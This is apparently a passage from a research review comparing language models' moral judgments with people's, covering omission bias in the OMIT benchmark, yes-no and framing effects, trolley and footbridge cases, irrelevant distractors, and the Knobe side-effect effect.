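| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 (appendix) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat (appendix) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (appendix) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
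| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 (appendix) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o (appendix) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The numbers followed by "B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias and was more consistent. The difference in omission bias was largest in the Llama family, where the rate was 49.1% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger one. Lee and colleagues don't treat this pattern as a general law, because the models in a family may also differ in their training.

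Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o showed more action bias than omission bias in the main test, so three of the 13 models did not favour inaction overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias rate but the highest action bias rate. The framing decided the outcome in 29% of its cases, slightly more than for GLM-4.6 (27.5%), whose omission bias rate was four times as high.

OMIT can't show whether any of these models favours inaction more than people do, because Lee and colleagues did not give the cases to people. Some people would presumably also say "no" twice about the deer, but it is unknown whether they would do so in 5% of cases or 50%.

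The rates also depend on how the researchers chose the cases. They began with 680 difficult dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection, and GPT-5 rewrote them as pairs, 657 of which were usable. GPT-4.1-mini then answered every pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do), a care ethicist (who starts from relationships and dependence) and a contractualist (who looks for grounds that nobody could reasonably reject). The researchers kept a pair only if one role consistently favoured one outcome and another role consistently favoured the opposite.

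This selection raised the omission bias rate. The eight main models averaged about 30% on the chosen cases, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the usable pairs and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones. The five added models averaged 16.6%, 7.5% and 5.7% on the same three sets. It makes sense to look for a bias in hard cases, where it has the most room to affect a decision. But the figures for all usable pairs, which are roughly half as high, better estimate how often a model would say "no" twice across the whole collection.

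### What two "no" answers can mean

In OMIT, "yes" always means acting and "no" always means not acting, so the benchmark cannot separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no". The same problem would arise in the roommate table if it had only the two questions about acting, because the respondent who favours inaction and the one who always says "no" answer both identically.

A weaker habit of saying "no" would also register as omission bias. Suppose a model says "no" with probability *p* regardless of the case. Its expected omission bias rate is *p*², its action bias rate is (1 − *p*)², and its consistent rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5, these are 25%, 25% and 50%. If *p* is 0.7, they are 49%, 9% and 42%. The actual rates for Llama-3.1-8B are 49.1%, 5.0% and 45.9%. This model may have a real preference for inaction, but saying "no" 70% of the time regardless of the case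 would produce nearly the same rates.

The direction of such a habit can differ between models and kinds of question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, but the paper's counts don't support this. A respondent with a settled view says "no" to one of these two wordings and "yes" to the other, so half the answers should be "no". GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time, but the other four models said it only 35% to 40% of the time, so they leaned towards "yes". For the "disagree" wording, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the negative option in a neutral question, but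 "no, I don't disagree" endorses the positive option.

Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that leaned towards "yes" on Braun's questions, where it answered "no" 37% of the time. On OMIT, it answered "no" 72% of the time, so a general bias towards "no" can't explain its OMIT result. The result could reflect a bias towards "no" that appears only on moral questions, or a preference for inaction.

In OMIT, doing nothing also always leaves the existing arrangement in place, so it doesn't separate omission bias from status quo bias, a preference for the current state over the alternatives. *CogBias* (2026) discusses the two biases together and credits Ritov and Baron with separating them in a 1992 experiment. In another OMIT case, you have scheduled a bank transfer to repay a relative, and the question is whether you will cancel it. An answer of "no" may reflect a preference for inaction or for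 keeping to the plan. A version where the transfer lapses unless you confirm it would distinguish the two, because keeping to the plan would then require an action.

In some of the cases, reversing the default also changes whether you override someone else's decision. Stopping the friend overrides the friend's decision about the deer, while telling a waiting friend to go ahead does not. This is a milder form of the problem Baron and Goodwin raised about trolley cases, where reversing the default brings in a second person. Lee and colleagues guarded against one version of it by never making the other person a superior, so that a model wouldn't say "no" out of obedience. A respondent could still think it wrong to interfere with a friend. The bank transfer avoids this problem because you prepared it yourself.

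### The pull of "no" in newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measures yes–no bias in ten models, but not their preference for inaction. The models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and Gemini 3 Flash, and all ten are newer than the four that Cheung and colleagues tested. Huang used 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues, and based the main results on 18. For each dilemma, Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it.

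Huang also varied whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first. With "yes" first and no reasoning before the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an option when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". A gap that large requires answering "no" to both questions almost every time. With "no" first, the gap was about 49 points. The average of the two, 70 points, is the model's preference for the word "no". The other 21 points of the 91-point gap came from a preference for whichever answer was listed last. Huang had fewer usable answers than planned for this model, so these figures are less certain than most of the others.

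The same lean towards "no" would produce the imbalance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's OMIT answers, where it said "no" both times in 39 cases and "yes" both times in only one. OMIT's prompt also lists "yes" first, the order that strengthened the lean in Huang's test. But the model was consistent in 82% of OMIT's cases, so whatever made it say "no" to almost everything in Huang's test had much less influence here. The questions may explain the difference. Someone who is undecided can honestly deny both approving and opposing, which Huang's method counts as bias because it treats the two as opposites. Someone asked whether to stop a friend, as in OMIT, has to either do it or not.

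Other new models behaved differently. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a gap of only 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to choose the answer that affirmed the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This tendency measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the ordinary format, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled it out. In OMIT, where affirming always means acting, a tendency to affirm would look like action bias.

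Reasoning before answering reduced the largest gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap shrank by 70 points, and all of Claude Opus 5's biases were small at its highest reasoning setting. But all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed some bias.

Huang's results also suggest another reading of OMIT's selection effect. Huang first measured each model's view of a dilemma, *θ*, from numerical ratings, on a scale from −1 (firmly against an option) to 1 (firmly for it). The probability that the model endorses the option is then

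*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)).

Here *m* is the effect of the wording, which adds to the model's view (*θ*) in one version of the question and subtracts from it in the other, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its view changes. If *m* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, an undecided model (*θ* = 0) endorses the option 62% of the time in one wording and 38% in the other. A model strongly in favour (*θ* = 0.8) endorses it 99% and 97% of the time. The same wording effect therefore makes a difference of 24 points in a hard case and 2 in an easy one.

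A small gap can mean that a model isn't easily swayed by wording or that the dilemmas were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the wording hardly changed its answers. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small gap, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and Huang attributes its gap to two large effects in opposite directions.

Lee and colleagues take the higher rate of omission bias in their selected cases as a sign that the benchmark measures what they intended, and suggest that the bias is more than an artefact of prompt wording. But they selected cases on which the five roles disagreed, where models are probably closer to undecided. Both an omission bias and a habit of saying "no" would have more effect in such cases, so the higher rate isn't evidence for one over the other.

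OMIT could ask each question in both wordings, as Cheung and colleagues did in Study 2. For the deer, this means also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", so that "yes" means doing nothing. Another solution is to drop the fixed answers, as Huang did by having models say in their own words what they would do and using two other models to classify the decisions. Both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored, and never assigned opposite choices to the same response. A model that states its decision about the deer in a sentence can't default to "no", and people could answer the same question in the same way.

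## Do models answer trolley cases as people do, and does irrelevant detail sway them?

Most tested models accept turning the trolley more readily than pushing the man, as people do. Some separate the two cases far more sharply than people do, almost always approving of turning the trolley and almost never of pushing the man.

### The switch and the footbridge

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 60 scenarios from Greene's research to 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003). Each respondent said whether a proposed action was appropriate and explained why. People endorsed the action more often in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, than in personal ones, such as the footbridge (*d* = 0.69). The models did the same (*d* = 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003).

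The models' answers varied little, which probably accounts for much of the increase. Endorsement rates for two kinds of dilemma can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so a *d* of 12.11 requires a standard deviation of about 8 points or less (100/12.11). Neither model was more willing than people to harm one person to help several, and text-davinci-003 was less willing in personal dilemmas. Both models date from 2022, so these results may not hold for current models.

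Garcia and colleagues then showed the answers to 153 other people, without saying which came from a model. On personal dilemmas, these readers agreed with the models more than with the human participants, although the difference was clear only for text-davinci-003, the model with the more exaggerated gap. Agreement covered both the verdict and the explanation, so readers may have been responding to better explanations.

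In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with bilingual Iranians who had answered the same 12 dilemmas in earlier studies. In one dilemma, respondents could push a man, flip a switch or do nothing. Both models chose the switch, as did 34% of the people, while 27% chose to push and 39% chose to do nothing. When the only question was whether to push, both models refused. Among the people, 37% of those who read the case in Persian, 35% of those who read it in English and half of those who read it in Arabic would have pushed.

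The study reports one answer per model for each question. A single refusal to push matches the majority of people, but it can't show whether the model would always refuse or would push a third of the time, the same rate as people. The answers also changed between versions. ChatGPT-5 made the same choice as ChatGPT-4 in 82% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice as its predecessor in 71%.

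The two models did not always favour inaction. In one case, a hospital director can save five patients by taking a young man off a ventilator. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT gave doing nothing a 1 and Claude gave it a 2. About three-quarters of the people gave it a 1.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar split across more developers. Seven of its eight models would pull the lever, while six refused to push the man. Gemini endorsed pushing, and Mistral's model declined to choose in either case.

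### How the question changes the gap

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put both cases to four models in several wordings, 100 times each. One prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Another described the case in full before asking the same question. A third named the problem and asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The footbridge prompts followed the same pattern. Two of the models, o3-mini and o3, are reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each table cell gives the percentage of answers that approved of the switch, then of the push.

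| Model | Named, "Should I?" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
| o3 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

When the prompt described the case, GPT-4o's gap was 100 points and o3-mini's was 29. Awad and colleagues' website visitors had a gap of 30 points, with 81% approving of the switch and 51% of the push. GPT-4o's gap was thus more than three times the human gap, while o3-mini's was about the same size, although o3-mini approved of both acts more often than people did. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 100 points when the prompt described the case but 8 when it asked about permissibility, so a researcher who used only one of these prompts could report a huge effect or almost none.

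Some of these changes may be reasonable. A person can think an act is permissible without thinking they should do it, which might explain why GPT-4o-mini called the push permissible 92% of the time but hardly ever recommended it. But o3 recommended the push in 43% of answers when the prompt described the case, and called it permissible in only 9% when the prompt named the case. The same explanation doesn't work for o3, because if one should push the man, pushing him must be permissible. The two prompts also differed in how much detail they gave, which may explain the mismatch but wouldn't justify it.

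The low figures for the shortest prompt mostly reflect refusals. In the switch case, GPT-4o said "yes" in 14% of answers and "no" in 17%, and gave no clear answer in the other 69%. In the footbridge case, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time. Counting every answer other than "yes" as a vote against the sacrifice would make both models look much less utilitarian than their actual verdicts do.

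GPT-4o-mini's perfect score at the switch is also doubtful. When Himmelreich changed the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still said "yes" 91% of the time. Neither reasoning model ever said "yes" to this version, as expected of a model that consistently favours pulling the lever. But a habit of saying "yes" can't fully explain GPT-4o-mini's answers, because it said "no" to nearly every request for advice about pushing the man.

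Answers also varied by date. GPT-4o approved of the switch in 30% of answers on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, although the prompt and model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model, such as a safety filter.

### Are models more utilitarian than people?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In their data, o1-mini approved of flipping the switch 99% of the time and of the footbridge push 40% of the time, compared with 42% and 0% for GPT-4o. Himmelreich checked their study and found that the difference in the switch case nearly vanished once the prompt described the case. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models approved of the push more often than GPT-4o with every wording, but usually in less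 than half of their answers.

Whether a model seems more or less utilitarian than people can depend on which case is tested. When the case was described, GPT-4o was more utilitarian than Awad and colleagues' visitors at the switch and less utilitarian on the footbridge. A researcher who tested only one case would miss that GPT-4o's answers differed more between the two cases than people's did.

The Moral Machine's dilemmas resemble the switch version of the trolley problem, because a self-driving car's course decides who dies and nobody has to push a victim. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models shared many human preferences, such as saving more lives, but Takemoto concluded that they may lean towards "more uncompromising decisions" than people.

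The 52-model follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found the same in many newer models. For GPT-4, being a pedestrian instead of a passenger raised a character's chance of being spared by 0.5, and being female raised it by 0.4. Among people, each effect was 0.1. Other models reversed a human preference instead of amplifying it. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured passengers.

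The follow-up summarises such differences as a distance. If *m*ᵢ is the effect of feature *i* on the model's choices and *h*ᵢ is its effect on people's, the distance is

*D* = √[Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)²],

where the sum runs over nine features. GPT-4 came closest to people, at 0.6, while a small Gemma 2 model was at 2.0. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be closer, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. The distance doesn't distinguish amplification from weakening. If a feature has an effect of 0.6 among people, a model with an effect of 0.9 and a model with an effect of 0.3 are equally far away.

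One of the nine features is whether the car stays on course or swerves, and a positive effect means the model prefers the car to stay on course. This measure of inaction is weaker evidence than the omission bias studies, because the follow-up used the prompts from Takemoto's earlier study, whose labels Oh and Demberg found to be unbalanced.

The word "utilitarian" also covers two separate attitudes, a willingness to harm some people for the greater good, which trolley cases test, and an impartial concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers'. Himmelreich cites research by Guy Kahane and colleagues suggesting that people who approve of sacrifices in trolley cases don't necessarily have this impartial concern and may be more self-centred than others.

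*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) measured the two attitudes separately in 15 models. It used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire with nine statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements concern instrumental harm, for example that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Five concern impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when donating it would help others greatly. Each model rated every statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the scale.

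| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Of the 11 models that answered the harm statements consistently enough to score, nine accepted instrumental harm significantly less than lay people did. Ten of 14 models scored significantly higher than lay people on impartial beneficence. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial" morality because it matches neither the public nor any of the groups of philosophers that the original research had sorted by moral theory. A thorough utilitarian would score high on both scales.

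That description fits the smaller models better than the larger ones. GPT-4 had the same beneficence score as lay people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. All three scored lower than lay people on instrumental harm, which is consistent with GPT-4o's refusal to push the man. The human scores come from only 282 people, most of them college-educated, but a survey of more than 15,000 people in Latin America found similar averages (3.88 and 3.38). The models are all from 2024 or earlier.

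### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing only the description while keeping the facts fixed is a stricter test of irrelevant influence than the trolley cases. In the disease problem, for example, most people chose the certain option when outcomes were described as lives saved, but not when they were described as deaths.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this effect with four scenarios. One is an outbreak that threatens 600 people, as in the disease problem, and the others concern a reserve fund, municipal equipment and a forest. In each, the safe option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. Each model saw every scenario in two separate versions, one describing what would be saved and the other what would be lost. In some runs, the model could first choose up to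 four cards with more information about the options.

| Model | Safe choices, "saved" wording | Safe choices, "lost" wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

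Without cards, all six models showed the human effect. Four had a larger gap than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but that experiment used one scenario and different participants, so the comparison is rough. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, whose gap was 19 points in decisions made after opening at most one card. The students always saw the outbreak and the fund described as gains, and the equipment and the forest as losses, so their gap mixes the effect of wording with that of topic and can't be compared directly with the models' gaps.

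The cards seem to make most models less sensitive to wording, but they mostly listed reasons against the gamble. Those reasons could have moved a model that preferred the gamble under the "lost" wording to the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as 400 certain deaths. That scenario is the closest to the textbook problem and the only one about human lives, so either familiarity or the mention of deaths might explain the gap.

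Rewording a question can change a model's advice without reversing it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for high-stakes advice, stating the same probability as a chance of gain or as a chance of loss. The category of recommendation changed in 32.4% of matched prompt sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals. The changes exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated answers, and restating the probabilities in a standard form greatly reduced them.

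Reasoning models may be less susceptible. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between money gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost unaffected by whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were affected considerably more than people. Because people and models faced the same gambles, the study is better evidence of amplification than a comparison with the disease problem.

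However, Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency is

1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|,

where *p* is the probability of choosing a given gamble. A respondent gets a perfect score by switching gambles when gains become losses. This makes sense if the losses mirror the gains, so that a chance of winning $100 becomes a chance of losing $100. It doesn't fit two descriptions of one outcome, for which a consistent respondent would keep the same choice. The result therefore suggests that reasoning models would also resist the "saved" and "lost" wordings, but does not test it. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models.

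### "Should" and "should not"

Describing outcomes as gains or losses sways people as well as models, though it affects some models more strongly. Sensitivity to the form of a question looks more specific to models, since the people in Cheung and colleagues' studies showed little or no yes–no bias. Elkins and Chun (2026) examined a related problem in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. They gave 23 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 14 ethical dilemmas with a proposed decision worded in four ways, and asked whether the model agreed. If the proposed action is theft and the goal is to save a life, the wordings amount to "they should steal", "they should not steal", "they should save the life even if it means stealing" and "they should not save the life if it means stealing".

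Agreeing with "should steal" counts as endorsing theft, and so does disagreeing with "should not steal". If *P*(*f*) is the share of answers that endorse the action under wording *f*, the model's score for a dilemma is

fragility = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*).

Suppose a model agrees with "should steal" 90% of the time and with "should not steal" 70% of the time. It endorses theft in 90% of its answers to the first wording and 30% of its answers to the second, so its fragility across the two is 0.6. A score of 0 means that the wording makes no difference.

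The average score was 0.52, and small open models scored 2.2 times as high as commercial ones. Scores also varied by domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 on financial dilemmas and 0 on medical ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.98 on financial dilemmas and 0 on educational ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0 in almost every domain. Asking models to reason reduced fragility in some cases but not all.

Elkins and Chun also report that some models endorsed an action in 80–97% of answers to the "should not" wording. They attribute this to a failure to process "not", but a model that always favours the action would also produce a high rate, by disagreeing with "should not". A high rate indicates a failure only if the same model rejects the action in the "should" wording. Even then, the cause could equally be a tendency to disagree with whatever the prompt proposes.

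The average probably overstates the problem, because the longer wordings aren't clearly equivalent to the shorter ones. Someone may disagree with "they should not save the life if it means stealing" because the life matters, without approving of theft. In a related study, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), people read the models' reasoning and found that, for one wording with a compound negation, 45.6% of the apparent endorsements actually opposed the action or refused to support it. The simple pair of "should" and "should not" avoids this difficulty, so conflicting answers to that pair are a real contradiction.

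### Passages with no bearing on the case

Psychologists have also reported that irrelevant surroundings affect people's moral behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers were more helpful when they were near a pleasant smell, such as cinnamon rolls. In another, lawnmower noise made people less likely to help. Philosophers and psychologists called situationists use such results to argue that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does. Their critics question the experiments, or reply that good character is real but rare.

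Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in models. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. An unpleasant passage might describe a foul smell, and an unpleasant image might show garbage. They placed each passage before moral questions from three existing collections and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

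Shaw and colleagues report both the average magnitude of the changes, which ignores their direction, and the average net change. If a passage raises the probability of an answer by 10 points in half the cases and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the average magnitude is 10 points and the net change is zero. In hard dilemmas, the average magnitude ranged from 10 to 21 points across the models. This shows that the judgments were unstable, but not that unpleasant passages made them worse.

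The net change matters more in easy cases, where one action is clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by 30 percentage points on average. But compared with neutral passages, they lowered it by no more than about 9 points in any model. At least about 21 of Llama's 30 points therefore came from adding any passage at all. The tone mattered much more when Gemma judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant passages raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage, and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

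The passages still changed the verdicts on longer stories from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum, but in no consistent direction. Images had weaker effects than text. GPT-4.1 was less affected than the small models, so the largest figures may not apply to the systems most people use. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in Gemma and Llama.

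These results go in the same direction as the human findings, since unpleasant surroundings seem to make people less helpful too. But the sizes of the effects can't be compared, because the human participants smelled or heard something real and researchers observed what they did, while the models read a description and answered a question. To show that models amplify a human effect, researchers would need to give people the same passages and dilemmas.

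It is also hard to guarantee that a passage is irrelevant. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, the effect did not shrink much, and the generated text suggests one reason. After a passage about a roommate who doesn't value cleanliness, the model wrote about whether the experience had put the user in a bad mood and might influence the user's decision. It used the passage as evidence of what the user was likely to do, although the question was what the user should do.

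## Do models show the Knobe effect and outcome effects, and are these errors?

The Knobe effect and the outcome effect concern judgments of someone who has already acted, whereas trolley and omission studies mostly concern what someone should do. Several models from 2023 showed both effects more strongly than people did.

### The chairman and the environment

In 2003, Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". The chairman foresees the side effect in both versions and is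 equally indifferent to it, yet 82% of those who read about harm said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said that he had helped it intentionally.

Almeida and colleagues gave both stories to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. The first three called the harm intentional in every answer and the help intentional in none, which gives a score of 1 on Cramér's *V*, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Llama 2 distinguished the stories less sharply and scored 0.39. Knobe's percentages correspond to about 0.59 if his two groups were equal in size. Llama 2 therefore seems to have shown a weaker effect than Knobe's participants, although Almeida and colleagues describe the effect as heightened in all four models.

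The models also rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more of both than people did. Claude 2.1 gave a praise rating of 3 every time, and its ratings differed less between the stories than people's did, even though its asymmetry in intention was the largest possible. Park and colleagues used the same chairman in their test of GPT-3.5, but they asked only about blame and praise, so their result doesn't show whether that model had the Knobe effect.

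The three models look less extreme next to a larger human study. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave a slightly shortened form of the story to 2,295 people drawn at random from the German population. The side effect was called intentional by 90.5% in the harm version and 7.5% in the help version. That gap is 83 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's sample. A model with a gap of 100 points therefore exceeds the German gap by 17 points and Knobe's by 41. The comparison is not exact, because the models read the original English and the Germans read a translation.

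The three models gave the answer that most people give, but without any dissent. They had the direction right but overstated the agreement.

The models' answers were also close to those predicted for some groups of Germans. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues estimated that the effect was 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and 11 points larger among people in managerial positions than among others. For native women in managerial positions with no religious affiliation, the predicted answers were 96.6% for harm and 1.3% for help, nearly the same as the models'. For religious men who were first-generation immigrants with young children, they were 71.2% and 42.9%. These estimates are exploratory, and the groups at the extremes are small, but they show that whether a model seems more extreme than people can depend greatly on which people it is compared with.

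The effect may also be absent in some samples. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 new scenarios to 416 Iranian students and found the asymmetry in none of the scenarios. This is weaker evidence than the German survey because only 26 students read each scenario, and the new scenarios, rather than the population, could explain the result. Still, a model that calls every harmful side effect intentional might be exaggerating a German or American pattern and contradicting an Iranian one.

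### Blame, or a moral concept of intention

Whether the models' answers are mistaken depends on why people answer as they do. On one account, people blame the chairman when he harms the environment, and this distorts their judgment of whether he did so intentionally. The judgment is mistaken, on this account, because whether someone acted intentionally depends on his state of mind, and the chairman's is the same in both stories. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues name Alicke and Nadelhoffer among the researchers who consider people's answers a mistake.

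The German data fit this account but don't establish it. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who called the harm intentional rated the chairman's blame at 5.3 on average, while those who said it wasn't intentional rated it at 3.7. Blaming him may have led the first group to see the harm as intentional, or seeing it as intentional may have led them to blame him more.

If blame distorts judgments of intentionality, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro reproduced a human error and made it more reliably than people do. Which of their answers was wrong depends on what acting intentionally requires. If it requires aiming at the result, the chairman neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally, and the models were wrong only about the harm. If foreseeing the result is enough, he did both intentionally, and they were wrong only about the help. A researcher scoring models on correctness has to choose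 between these standards rather than just check that the two answers match, since matching answers could both be wrong.

Knobe instead holds that people apply the concept of intentional action correctly, and that moral considerations are part of how the concept works. The harm was intentional and the help was not, because the harm was bad and the help was good. On this view, the three models gave the right answer every time, while the average German respondent gave it about nine times in ten, so the models' uniformity would be an improvement on people.

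Knobe argues that moral considerations also enter into other concepts that look purely factual, such as causation. Almeida and colleagues tested this with an experiment by Icard and colleagues. A boss tells Suzy to come in at nine and either allows Billy to come in then or forbids it. Both arrive at nine and set off a motion detector that responds only when more than one person is in the room. People agree more strongly that Billy caused the alarm when the boss had forbidden him to come. If one person is enough to set off the detector, they agree less strongly when he had been forbidden.

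Icard and colleagues explain the reversal by supposing that a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if Billy had obeyed it. His obedience would have prevented the alarm if the detector needed two people, but not if it needed only one, because Suzy would have set it off anyway.

All four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in cases like the first one. In the second kind, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned towards the human reversal, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. Those two models showed the moral influence on causal judgment but not the limits it has in people. If Knobe is right that such influences are part of the concepts, a model still has to apply them where people do. The chairman story can't test whether a model does this, since it contains only one harmful case and one helpful one.

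### Saying "intentionally" in order to condemn

According to a third account, people don't mean quite what they say. They say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because denying it may seem to excuse him. Lindauer and Southwood tested this in 2021 by giving participants another way to condemn him. Participants could agree with a statement that he had not harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. People who read the harm story agreed with this statement about as much as people who read the help story agreed that he hadn't helped intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the effect disappears once people can condemn the chairman strongly enough in another way.

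In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler reply that people may accept a long statement without accepting each of its parts. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, one for each combination of whether the chairman had acted intentionally and whether he was responsible. Participants could therefore hold him responsible without saying that he had acted intentionally. Even so, 52% gave first place to the statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally and was responsible, and 21% to the statement that he was responsible but had not acted intentionally.

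In a further test, 54 people rated whether the chairman was responsible and blameworthy before rating whether he had harmed the environment intentionally. If they had called the harm intentional only to condemn him, answering the first question should have removed their reason to do so. They still tended to call it intentional, and nobody agreed that he was responsible while denying that he had acted intentionally. The tenth of Germans who denied intention still gave him a fair amount of blame, so some people do make both judgments, but they are a minority.

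Almeida and colleagues had each model rate blame or praise before asking about intention, so the models could already have expressed blame through the rating. Three of them still called every harm intentional. A need to express blame therefore seems a poor explanation of their answers, unless a rating on a scale doesn't express blame strongly enough. A model could also have learned the human way of answering from text, whatever social pressure originally produced it.

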